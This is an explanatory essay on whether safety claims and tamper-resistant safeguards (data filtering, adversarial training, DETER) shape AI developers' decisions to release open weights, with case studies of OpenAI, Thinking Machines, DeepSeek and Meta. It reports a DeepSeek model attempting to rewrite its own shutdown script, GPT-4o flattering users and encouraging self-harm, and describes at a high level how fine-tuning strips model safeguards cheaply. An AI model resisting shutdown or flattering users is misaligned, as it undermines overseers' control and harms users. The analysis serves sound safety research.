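# Do safety claims decide whether AI developers release open weights?

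## What an open-weight release involves and how a safety claim could change it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have published open-weight language models, and in August 2025 OpenAI did so for the first time since 2019. Other leading models stay on their developers' servers, and the public can use them only through an app or a programming interface. Open release lets universities, small companies and poorer countries work with models they could not afford to train. It also lets people remove a model's safeguards. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such attempts, and both supporters and critics of open release have tended to assume that success would lead developers to publish more capable models. That assumption holds only if safety findings change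 what developers decide, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

### What a developer hands over

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and they hold what the model has learned. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gibibytes, small enough for a portable drive, and runs on a single data-centre processor. The smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Some other models need far more hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the processors needed to run DeepSeek's V3 locally at about $256,000, excluding servers, though someone who has the file can also rent the hardware.

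Developers choose among several levels of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists them from most closed to most open: models that nobody outside the developer can use, hosted apps and programming interfaces, interfaces that allow fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), downloadable weights, and weights released with training data and code. Most AI models called "open-source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and code. The major step for safety is making the weights downloadable, because the file then leaves the developer's machines.

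Until a developer releases a model's weights, every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can identify users, watch for misuse, limit how fast they send requests and block their accounts, as Solaiman and colleagues describe. It can also tighten its filters or switch the model off. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer loses all of these controls once users have the weights.

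In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which the company had no means of recalling. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere, and a developer that publishes a corrected version cannot make people switch to it.

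A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time but can never take them back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this as a defining feature of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A company that withholds weights can reconsider every month, while a decision to publish them has to hold up against methods of altering the model that nobody has invented yet. A finding that would be good enough for a hosted service, where the developer can correct a mistake, may therefore not be good enough for a model that people can download.

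An open-weight release also doesn't include the server-side filters, the separate programs that usually screen a hosted model's requests and answers. A developer can publish those programs too, but the user decides whether to run them, and Casper and colleagues call disabling them trivial. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Someone who downloads the weights gets something closer to the 40% model, although this finding covers only one model and one kind of misbehaviour.

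The released weights retain the effects of the model's training, including its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, but this tendency is fragile. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even techniques meant to resist such tampering, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). One capable team can strip the safeguards and repost the model, as Tse and colleagues note, and users who lack the skill or hardware to do this themselves can then download the altered version.

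*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning interface, and argues that restricting weights therefore leaves much of the weakness in place. This seems right about fine-tuning but less persuasive about control, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect what customers submit and can stop offering the service.

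### Tamper resistance and marginal risk

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard inside the weights survives deliberate further training or editing. It is usually measured by the training examples, computing time or money needed to undo the safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make the work onerous. One promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less knowledge for an attacker to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, presented such filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that result, arguing that the apparent resistance came from how the researchers had represented the model's parameters, and that a similar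 change of representation gives an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance with little effort. Whichever side is right, a finding of tamper resistance depends on the attacks tried so far, and a better attack may appear after the weights are released.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. Its size depends on the baseline used for comparison. A model that can explain a difficult step in making a toxin adds a lot of risk compared with a world without modern AI, but almost none if a freely downloadable model already explains the step equally well. Today's baseline includes strong Chinese open-weight models. Total risk can still rise when each release adds little, because small additions can accumulate.

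A developer can call a release acceptably safe on different grounds. It may say that the safeguards are hard to remove, that the model is too weak to do serious harm even without them, or that others have already published something as dangerous. OpenAI used the last two arguments in its model card for gpt-oss. It trained the larger model for harmful use and concluded that the model still fell short of the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy. It also reported that existing open models nearly matched the altered model on most of the biological evaluations. Neither finding depends on safeguards surviving tampering. The term "safety claim" covers all these grounds, but evidence that one kind of claim influences releases may not apply to the others.

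### Three things a safety claim can do

A safety claim may persuade a developer to release weights it would otherwise have withheld. We call this route the licensing channel, which is unrelated to copyright licences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes close to describing it when it urges developers to invest in durable safeguards to accommodate increasingly advanced open-weight models.

Safety work may also stop or delay a release that the developer would otherwise have made, either because a result was bad or because there was no good one. Or a safety claim may simply justify a release that the developer had already decided on. Such a claim reassures customers and regulators but doesn't affect whether the developer releases the weights.

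Outsiders struggle to tell these apart because the published statements can be identical. For example, a hypothetical company, Halden, might publish this statement in June: "We trained the model towards harmful use. It stayed below our danger threshold. We are therefore releasing the weights."

Perhaps Halden's board had voted in March to keep the weights private and reversed itself when the result came in, which would be licensing. Or perhaps Halden routinely publishes its models and had planned to release this one in May, but an early test looked alarming. The evaluators had the release postponed, then discovered a scoring error and cleared the model a month later. In that case, the safety work delayed the release by a month without making it more likely. Or perhaps the chief executive had announced the release in January, the cloud partners had signed their contracts, and the evaluators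 got two weeks at the end, when nobody was prepared to act on a bad result. The word "therefore" in Halden's statement would then be false, and readers of the statement could not know that.

A claim is pivotal if the release decision would have been different without it. In the January version of the story, Halden's claim is not pivotal, however careful the testing was. A claim based on a sloppy test can still be pivotal, because an evaluation's influence on the decision is separate from its quality.

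Stopping and licensing can also occur in the same case. Suppose a company would withhold a model that failed its test, and a stronger safeguard lets that model pass. The safeguard then leads to the release, even though the company intended to publish from the start. Evidence that a developer is willing to stop a release is therefore consistent with licensing, but it doesn't show that licensing has ever happened. For that, a developer must have been holding a model back and then released it because of the safety claim.

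### Four tests for telling them apart

Companies seldom publish minutes of the meetings where they decide whether to release weights, so outsiders must rely mostly on dates, written rules and the companies' behaviour. Outsiders can use this evidence to answer four questions about a decision, but no single answer is enough to show whether a safety claim determined it.

*Did the developer promise the release before the safety result existed?* If so, the result probably did not cause the release, because the developer already intended it. This inference is weaker if the promise was conditional on testing, or if staff already had encouraging results from an earlier version. Companies also break promises, so an early announcement does not prove that the developer would have ignored a terrible result. The absence of a public promise is weak evidence either way, because the company may have decided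 privately long before and stayed quiet for ordinary commercial reasons. This test is much more useful for casting doubt on the claim that a safety result led to a release than for confirming it.

If a developer says beforehand what result would stop a release, others can at least tell when it ignores that result. Medical researchers often write down their analysis before a trial begins so that they cannot choose a flattering one afterwards. Zhang proposes that developers do the same for their assumptions about attackers, and the same reasoning applies to release thresholds. Many large developers now have if-then policies of this kind, though Zhang notes that their effectiveness is largely untested and that they may not hold under pressure.

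On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it would not release the weights of a model that matched or surpassed the frontier in a risk area, unless its analysis left a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally. By the next day the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders cannot see the margin or be sure that the rule still applies.

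The wording of a rule also affects whether a company releases a model's weights. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, many results will be inconclusive. A company that releases unless it finds danger will then publish the weights, while a company with the same evidence that withholds them until it has shown safety will not. A threshold can also be so high that no current model comes near it, so it doesn't prevent any releases for now.

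The most direct evidence that safety findings affect releases would be an adverse result that changed one, because the developer would have given something up. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending any release that crosses a red line and staging those that carry lesser but real risks. Their example of staging is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Citing the risk of harmful use, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access through its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This looks like a delay motivated by safety, but it is Z.AI's own account, in a framework it co-wrote, and it describes a concern about risk, not a failed test. A company may also have other reasons to sell access to a model before releasing its weights.

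It is hard to tell why a developer has no cancelled release on record. It may never have seen a bad result, it may have quietly retrained the model until the result improved, or it may have published the weights anyway without disclosing the result. A documented cancellation is good evidence that a bad result can stop a release, but it does not show whether a favourable result has ever led that developer to publish weights it meant to keep.

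*Do developers with weaker safeguards release less?* This test compares companies instead of examining a single one. If release generally required durable safeguards, developers without them should release weights less often. If those developers release just as freely, durable safeguards cannot be a general precondition, although they might still be decisive for an unusually cautious company.

Developers also differ in what they sell, how capable their models are and which laws they face, and any of these differences could distort the comparison. A cautious company is likely both to build stronger safeguards and to publish fewer weights, which could make safeguards appear to discourage openness even if they have no such effect. Safeguards are also hard to measure. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' model cards often omit how much data they filtered or how much computing they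 used to filter it, and the dispute over *Deep Ignorance* suggests that even published results may not rank models reliably. The comparison is most informative when developers' safety practices differ greatly, for instance when one company tests its model by training it to be harmful and another publishes comparable weights without reporting any such testing.

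## The view that tamper resistance leads developers to release more

A developer might keep a strong model's weights private because someone could retrain the model to help with a biological weapon. If researchers found a way to make that retraining slow and expensive, the developer would have less to fear and might release the weights.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

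1. The risk of misuse keeps some developers from publishing weights they would otherwise publish.
2. A safeguard that survives tampering lowers that risk.
3. Developers, or the governments that regulate them, notice the lower risk and act on it.
4. Developers then publish more capable weights than they would have done.

At least one developer has come close to fully endorsing this view. Thinking Machines, the American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* rejects indiscriminate release but says that a model held back today may become safe enough to open later. It also says, "Each new defense lets us open models that were previously too risky to release." These defenses include tamper resistance, but also measures such as outside testing and work on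 protecting other people's software from attack.

It is hard to check whether misuse risk stops companies from releasing weights, because a company can have several reasons for keeping them private. A company that earns money by selling access to its model would still have a commercial reason to withhold the weights even if a better safeguard removed the concern about misuse.

The benefit of a durable safeguard is less disputed. Tse and colleagues argue that because the developer's other controls end at release, the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training by others. They also advise developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A durable safeguard would reduce the need for that extra caution, but only for the harms it covers.

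The same framework shows how a developer might act on such evidence. It allows full release when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that others have altered for harmful use. A safeguard that survived tampering could therefore move a model from staged to full release, which would make the licensing channel a written rule. However, the framework is only a recommendation, and Z.AI's part in writing it doesn't show that Z.AI makes its own release decisions this way. DeepSeek's December policy at least gives the company a point at which it could consider the evidence, since ChinaTechNews reports that a model approved for online use needs a separate approval before its weights are released.

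Governments could produce the same effect. *Beyond the Binary* recommends granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety, with government safety institutes developing the thresholds and test methods. Safeguards might also prevent a ban. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, mentions that some AI safety experts predict governments will soon prohibit open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues suggest that good safeguards would help avoid a backlash. If safeguards did prevent a ban, they would lead to more releases even if no company changed its mind about releasing weights, because companies that wanted to release them would still be allowed to.

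### Why some people want this and others fear it

The optimistic argument starts from the value of open models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long warned about dangerous AI, but his *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they are free apart from the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses and researchers. If safeguards could reliably remove dangerous capabilities, more models would fit that description.

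Hedlin adds a geopolitical reason. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and he argues that the United States, with its safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, is better placed to develop safeguards that are hard to remove. New American models would then spread those safeguards around the world. He compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. To get the models built, he wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards.

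This plan would probably help ordinary users more than it would hinder determined attackers. A hospital that wants a cheap model it can run on its own machines may well pick the safer one. Someone planning an attack will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so a safer American model would do little to stop them if an equally capable alternative is available.

Some people accept the same premises but worry about the result, because a company releases a whole model while a safeguard covers only some of what the model can do. In an invented example, a company publishes a model only if it estimates the total misuse risk at 10 units or less. Its newest model carries 8 units of biological risk and 4 units of cyber risk, so the company keeps the weights private. A new safeguard then cuts the biological risk to 2. The total falls to 6, so the company publishes the model, including the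 4 units of cyber risk that the safeguard did not reduce.

Before the safeguard existed, the public faced no risk from downloaded copies of this model. Now it faces 6 units of risk, 4 of which come from hacking ability that the safeguard doesn't affect. If somebody later defeats the safeguard, the total rises to 12. The company would have refused to release the weights at that level of risk, but it can't take them back.

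A supporter of open models can reply that the public also gained a useful model, that defenders can use it too, and that 6 units was within a limit the company had considered acceptable. That reply is reasonable if the estimates are roughly right, but Tse and colleagues warn that the methods used to evaluate safeguards can make them look more durable than they are. They also cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they do with safeguards intact and what they can do without them. Overestimating durability would therefore do the most damage with the most capable models, which are also the ones that better safeguards are supposed to let developers release.

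Suppose the company in the example would have published its model anyway. The safeguard would then cut the public's risk from 12 units to 6 without causing an additional release. Safeguard research would be straightforwardly useful, but it wouldn't lead to the additional releases that both the hopeful and the worried sides expect. The worry about spreading capability therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that safeguards change developers' release decisions.

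### Training a model against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training is easy to undo because it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase the knowledge after the main training, have mostly been easy to undo too. Tse and colleagues report that as few as ten training examples could break state-of-the-art versions.

Some researchers responded by including the attacker in the training process. The developer takes a copy of the model and trains the copy towards the harmful ability, as an attacker would. It measures how much of the ability came back, and then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this many times, while a separate part of the training keeps the model good at ordinary tasks. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

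L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harmful(A(θ))

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_useful is the model's error on ordinary tasks, which should be low, and L_harmful is its error on harmful tasks after the attack, which should stay high. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. The method's weakness is in A, because the developer can simulate only some attacks and a real attacker can try others.

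Tamirisa and colleagues presented a prominent tamper-resistance method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in August 2024. They reported that it resisted much more fine-tuning than earlier safeguards while preserving ordinary abilities. That December, Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that defences which looked durable under one set of test conditions could fail under another. O'Brien and colleagues cite this critique and a 2025 study as evidence that Tamirisa's method resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They left the method out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

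The pattern goes beyond one method. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, according to Casper and colleagues, while tests by other researchers found that the best methods withstand around several hundred training steps. One step usually processes several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Several hundred steps is still not much of an obstacle, because anyone who can run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, as O'Brien and colleagues observe.

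### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

The filter had two stages. First, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology with possible weapons relevance. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, which cleared more than 90% of the documents using almost no computing. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then assessed the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and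 removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of those in the main training phase, including a good deal of harmless biology.

The researchers then trained the finished models on biology text like the text they had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. The filtering also held up when the researchers trained the models on unrelated text, which quickly wore down the other safeguards. Standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning showed no loss outside biology, although the researchers accept that removing so much text might have effects that these tests miss.

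On the usual multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The improved test still uses harmless facts as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and it does not measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

Resistance to 300 million tokens is also less expensive to overcome than it sounds. Each of the team's attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues say the stand-in documents and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But they say nobody knows how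 much effort an attacker would need to put into a dataset to get a useful result.

The most important limit of filtering is that a model that never learned a fact can still use it after reading it in a document or search result. The researchers tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, generated from scientific abstracts. They asked it for questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract but would struggle with otherwise. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models worse at using supplied material. None of the defences held when the researchers combined further training with supplied documents.

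It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their own subjects better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge would be less useful to an attacker, even with a search engine, than one that has it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

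Filtering seems to suppress scientific knowledge that appears in a limited set of documents, but it does little about general tendencies such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list filtering for such skills as an open question. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

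The most promising safeguard covers biological knowledge but not hacking, so a developer that relied on it to publish a stronger model would probably also publish stronger hacking ability. This is the best support for the worry that tamper resistance will lead developers to release dangerous capabilities.

### Stronger results in 2026

Several groups have since built on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so the model loses less useful text. The paper also reports that a developer could teach the removed material back to a filtered model fairly efficiently, though this would still be expensive for an attacker. It suggests offering a filtered version to the public and the complete one to trusted users. A company could adapt this by publishing the weights of the filtered version and keeping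 the complete one on its servers. The company would then give up less by releasing weights, which helps the case for licensing.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reports the largest gain over filtering in recent work. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Once every 50 training steps, they also trained the model on some of the removed documents with the update reversed, which made it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers a model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

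| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
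| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the releases people worry about are of large models. At the largest size, the method barely affected the model's predictions of general text, but it harmed answers about biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

The safeguard is less impressive in absolute terms. The largest model had been trained on roughly 21 billion tokens, and undoing the safeguard took about 0.01 per cent as much text. By that measure, an attacker still has a very large advantage over the developer. However, the model remained worse than the filtered model at answering medical questions until the end of the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran, which is longer than the headline figure implies.

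These figures are not directly comparable with those from *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone still gave protection after 300 million tokens, compared with only 0.1 million here. *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions about biological threats, while this study measured how well a model predicted medical papers, and the two used models of different sizes and covered different subjects. A regulator who wanted to require "resistance to 100 million tokens" would first have to define resistance. Papers in the field use different attacks and measures, which *TamperBench* (2026) describes as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. As a remedy, it offers a common set of nine attacks, tested on 21 open-weight models.

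No one has publicly shown that these methods protect a model near the frontier. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and more than 100 times as many as the largest model in *DETER*. Larger models might learn a filtered subject from less remaining material, or work out from general science what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on general language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering had more effect in the larger models. The paper leaves open whether this finding would carry over to specialised biological models.

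Other ideas are at an earlier stage. Some researchers are trying to confine certain abilities to separate modules that a developer could leave out of the published file, and others want to encrypt parts of a model so that it runs only with permission. Tse and colleagues report that the modular approach has worked only at small scale and that encryption is unproven in frontier models.

### What developers report using

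If durable safeguards were already leading to releases, developers would have some reason to advertise them. Casper and colleagues looked for such safeguards in the technical reports of 16 open-weight models or model families. Ten were language models released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of that October. The other six were image and video generators, chosen because people commonly use such models to make deepfakes. The table shows how many reports mention each kind of safeguard, however briefly.

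| Safeguard | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 | 0 |

Half of the reports mention choosing data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Some of those passages concern the later safety training and don't cover removing dangerous knowledge from the main training data, which is the method with the best evidence. Filtering has also had uneven results in practice. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt proved ineffective in gpt-oss.

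gpt-oss is also the only model with reported tampering tests. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes harmful training used to measure how dangerous the model could become, not how long a safeguard lasts. A model could do well on such a test simply because it is weak.

Casper and colleagues stress that a model may have a safeguard that its report doesn't mention. Their survey also ends only two months after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, too soon for most developers to have trained a new model with its methods, so it is weak evidence about whether developers would adopt filtering now. But durable safeguards were probably not a general condition of release in 2025, because the surveyed organisations published some of the world's most popular open models and none reported training for tamper resistance. The survey doesn't cover models that cautious companies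 kept private, which a better safeguard might lead them to release.

Companies' funding choices are another reason to doubt this view. Casper and colleagues describe private developers' incentives to build robust safeguards for open models as limited. If a company believed that a better safeguard would let it publish a valuable model, it should be willing to pay for one. Perhaps the companies that like publishing weights don't feel held back, while those that feel held back have other reasons for staying closed. Or each company may hope that another will do the research, since the results are usually public.

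### The reasons given for Inkling

If tamper resistance has made any open-weight release possible, the most likely example is from Thinking Machines. The company explicitly makes the licensing argument, and it published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026, almost a year after *Deep Ignorance* came out. It also has a business reason to care about what users can do with weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

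Thinking Machines gave a different reason for the release: it concluded that its models were unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. The company tested the models, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tasks compared with existing open-weight models. The company also said that refusals are not a durable safeguard and that removing dangerous knowledge by filtering data is still an active research question.

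*Deep Ignorance* makes a similar argument about its own models. Its risk statement explained that they were weaker than existing open-weight models of similar size, so even the filter's developers did not need it to justify the release. They published an unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones for comparison, but withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

No developer appears to have publicly cited tamper resistance as a reason for releasing a model's weights. A case could still emerge, because the better methods are recent and companies don't publish all their reasoning. Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and it plans to publish more detailed criteria for widening access and for stopping. If it then withheld a model over biological risk and later released a filtered version because the filtering had withstood tampering,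 that would be good evidence that tamper resistance leads developers to release more.

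## The view that competition and business strategy decide

Thinking Machines is unusual in saying that better defences will lead it to publish more. Other companies may decide mainly on business grounds. They would publish weights only when that helps them or their country, and would cite safety because it sounds better than a financial motive.

OpenAI's early history fits this explanation. When it was founded in 2015, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish code, and it released its first language model, GPT-1, openly. It published a weaker version of GPT-2 before the full one, citing dangers such as influence campaigns, and it kept GPT-3's weights private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts this history and notes that some observers linked the secrecy to the models becoming worth selling. But a model that can do more harm usually brings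 in more revenue too, so we can't infer from the timing whether OpenAI was worried or wanted the revenue.

Business considerations could decide whether a model is released even at a company that takes safety seriously. Suppose, as a simplification, that a company expects to gain G dollars from publishing a model, after lost sales, and estimates the cost of possible misuse at H dollars. H includes lawsuits, bad publicity and whatever the company would pay simply to avoid hurting people. The company publishes if G is greater than H.

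In an invented example, a new safeguard cuts H from $10 million to $4 million. A chip maker that expects to gain $60 million from publishing the weights does so with or without the safeguard, and a company that would lose $200 million in subscriptions keeps them private either way. The safeguard changes the decision only for a company whose gain from publishing is between $4 million and $10 million.

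The business explanation can hold even if executives care about safety, as long as the commercial stakes are, in most cases, much larger than the difference a safeguard makes. That could change as models become more dangerous. If a safeguard cut H from $500 million to $40 million, the chip maker would change its decision too.

### What a company gains by giving weights away

The most obvious gain from releasing weights is adoption. If thousands of companies build on one model, their tools and improvements fit that model, and its developer can use them. Björkegren cites Meta's 2024 figure of nearly 350 million downloads for its Llama models. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even while rivals earned more by selling access.

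Licence terms are further evidence of this motive. Meta published its small Muse Glimmer model in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions. According to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, this licence is more permissive than any Llama licence, and the change was aimed at hardware makers and software sellers who won't build a product on a licence with conditions attached. The change removed Meta's list of forbidden uses. Such a list does little to stop criminals, but it was a safety measure, and Meta gave it up to make adoption easier.

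Free models can also raise demand for something else the company sells. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Open models are complements to processors, rented computing and, in Meta's case, apps that carry advertising. Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models cost users 70–90% less than equally capable closed ones.

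The evidence on recruiting is more mixed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that openness helped Meta hire because researchers want to work on open systems that many people will use. The following year Meta brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in a deal that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts at $15 billion. His team's first model was closed. Meta evidently thought it could hire researchers without openness, even if openness may help attract them.

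A company may also release open weights to weaken its rivals, since few customers will pay much for something they can get free elsewhere. Björkegren cites research on one marketplace where the share of open models moved with their price and ability relative to closed ones, which suggests that the two compete. The software engineer Addy Osmani quotes a developer who guessed that Meta set low prices for a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, in response to GLM-5.2 from China's Z.AI. Companies seldom admit to publishing a model to hurt a competitor, so the evidence that open weights have this effect is stronger than the evidence that companies release them for this reason.

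Companies do talk about national influence. Nolan reports that Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world and has asked the US government to remove obstacles to them. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Wang expects developers in China to use Meta's open models and considers this good. Chinese developers also have national motives.

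The patriotic argument is also useful to a company that wants something from its government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has defended distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation and Chinese open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A company trying to catch up has more to gain from permissive rules on distillation than the companies whose models it would learn from.

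### What bond prices can and can't tell us

Björkegren's own study uses market prices, so it might seem to offer harder evidence about commercial motives. It covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. For each one, Björkegren tracked interest rates on US bonds from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after, using a method that accounts for overlap between releases close together.

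Long-term government bond yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. The difference didn't depend noticeably on how capable the models were or whether they came from China.

Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, perhaps because they expect different people to profit. But the study measures the beliefs of people who trade bonds, and provides no direct evidence of why a developer published a model. Its measure of those beliefs also depends on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bond prices, and Björkegren warns that there is little data so far. A single company's decisions over several years are more useful for studying motives, and Meta has changed its approach to open weights more often than any other large developer.

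### Meta's first Llama models

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Someone leaked the weights a week later. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, as Björkegren recounts.

Between those two releases, Meta trained a chat version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. That training can't have been a condition for opening the weights, because Meta also published the base version, which lacked it.

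Zuckerberg set out his reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that spreading AI widely would stop any one group from dominating. He also gave business reasons. Apple's control of its phones had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He wrote that publishing Llama wouldn't undercut Meta's revenue because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models.

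Earlier that year Zuckerberg had also said Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed so much that publishing it seemed irresponsible. He stated this condition in advance but didn't say what test result would meet it, so an outsider couldn't have told whether Meta had broken it.

His remark about revenue is more informative because it implies that Meta would have a reason to close its models if it started selling access to them.

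### The turn towards closed models

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's statement *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a possible sign that Meta was preparing to publish less.

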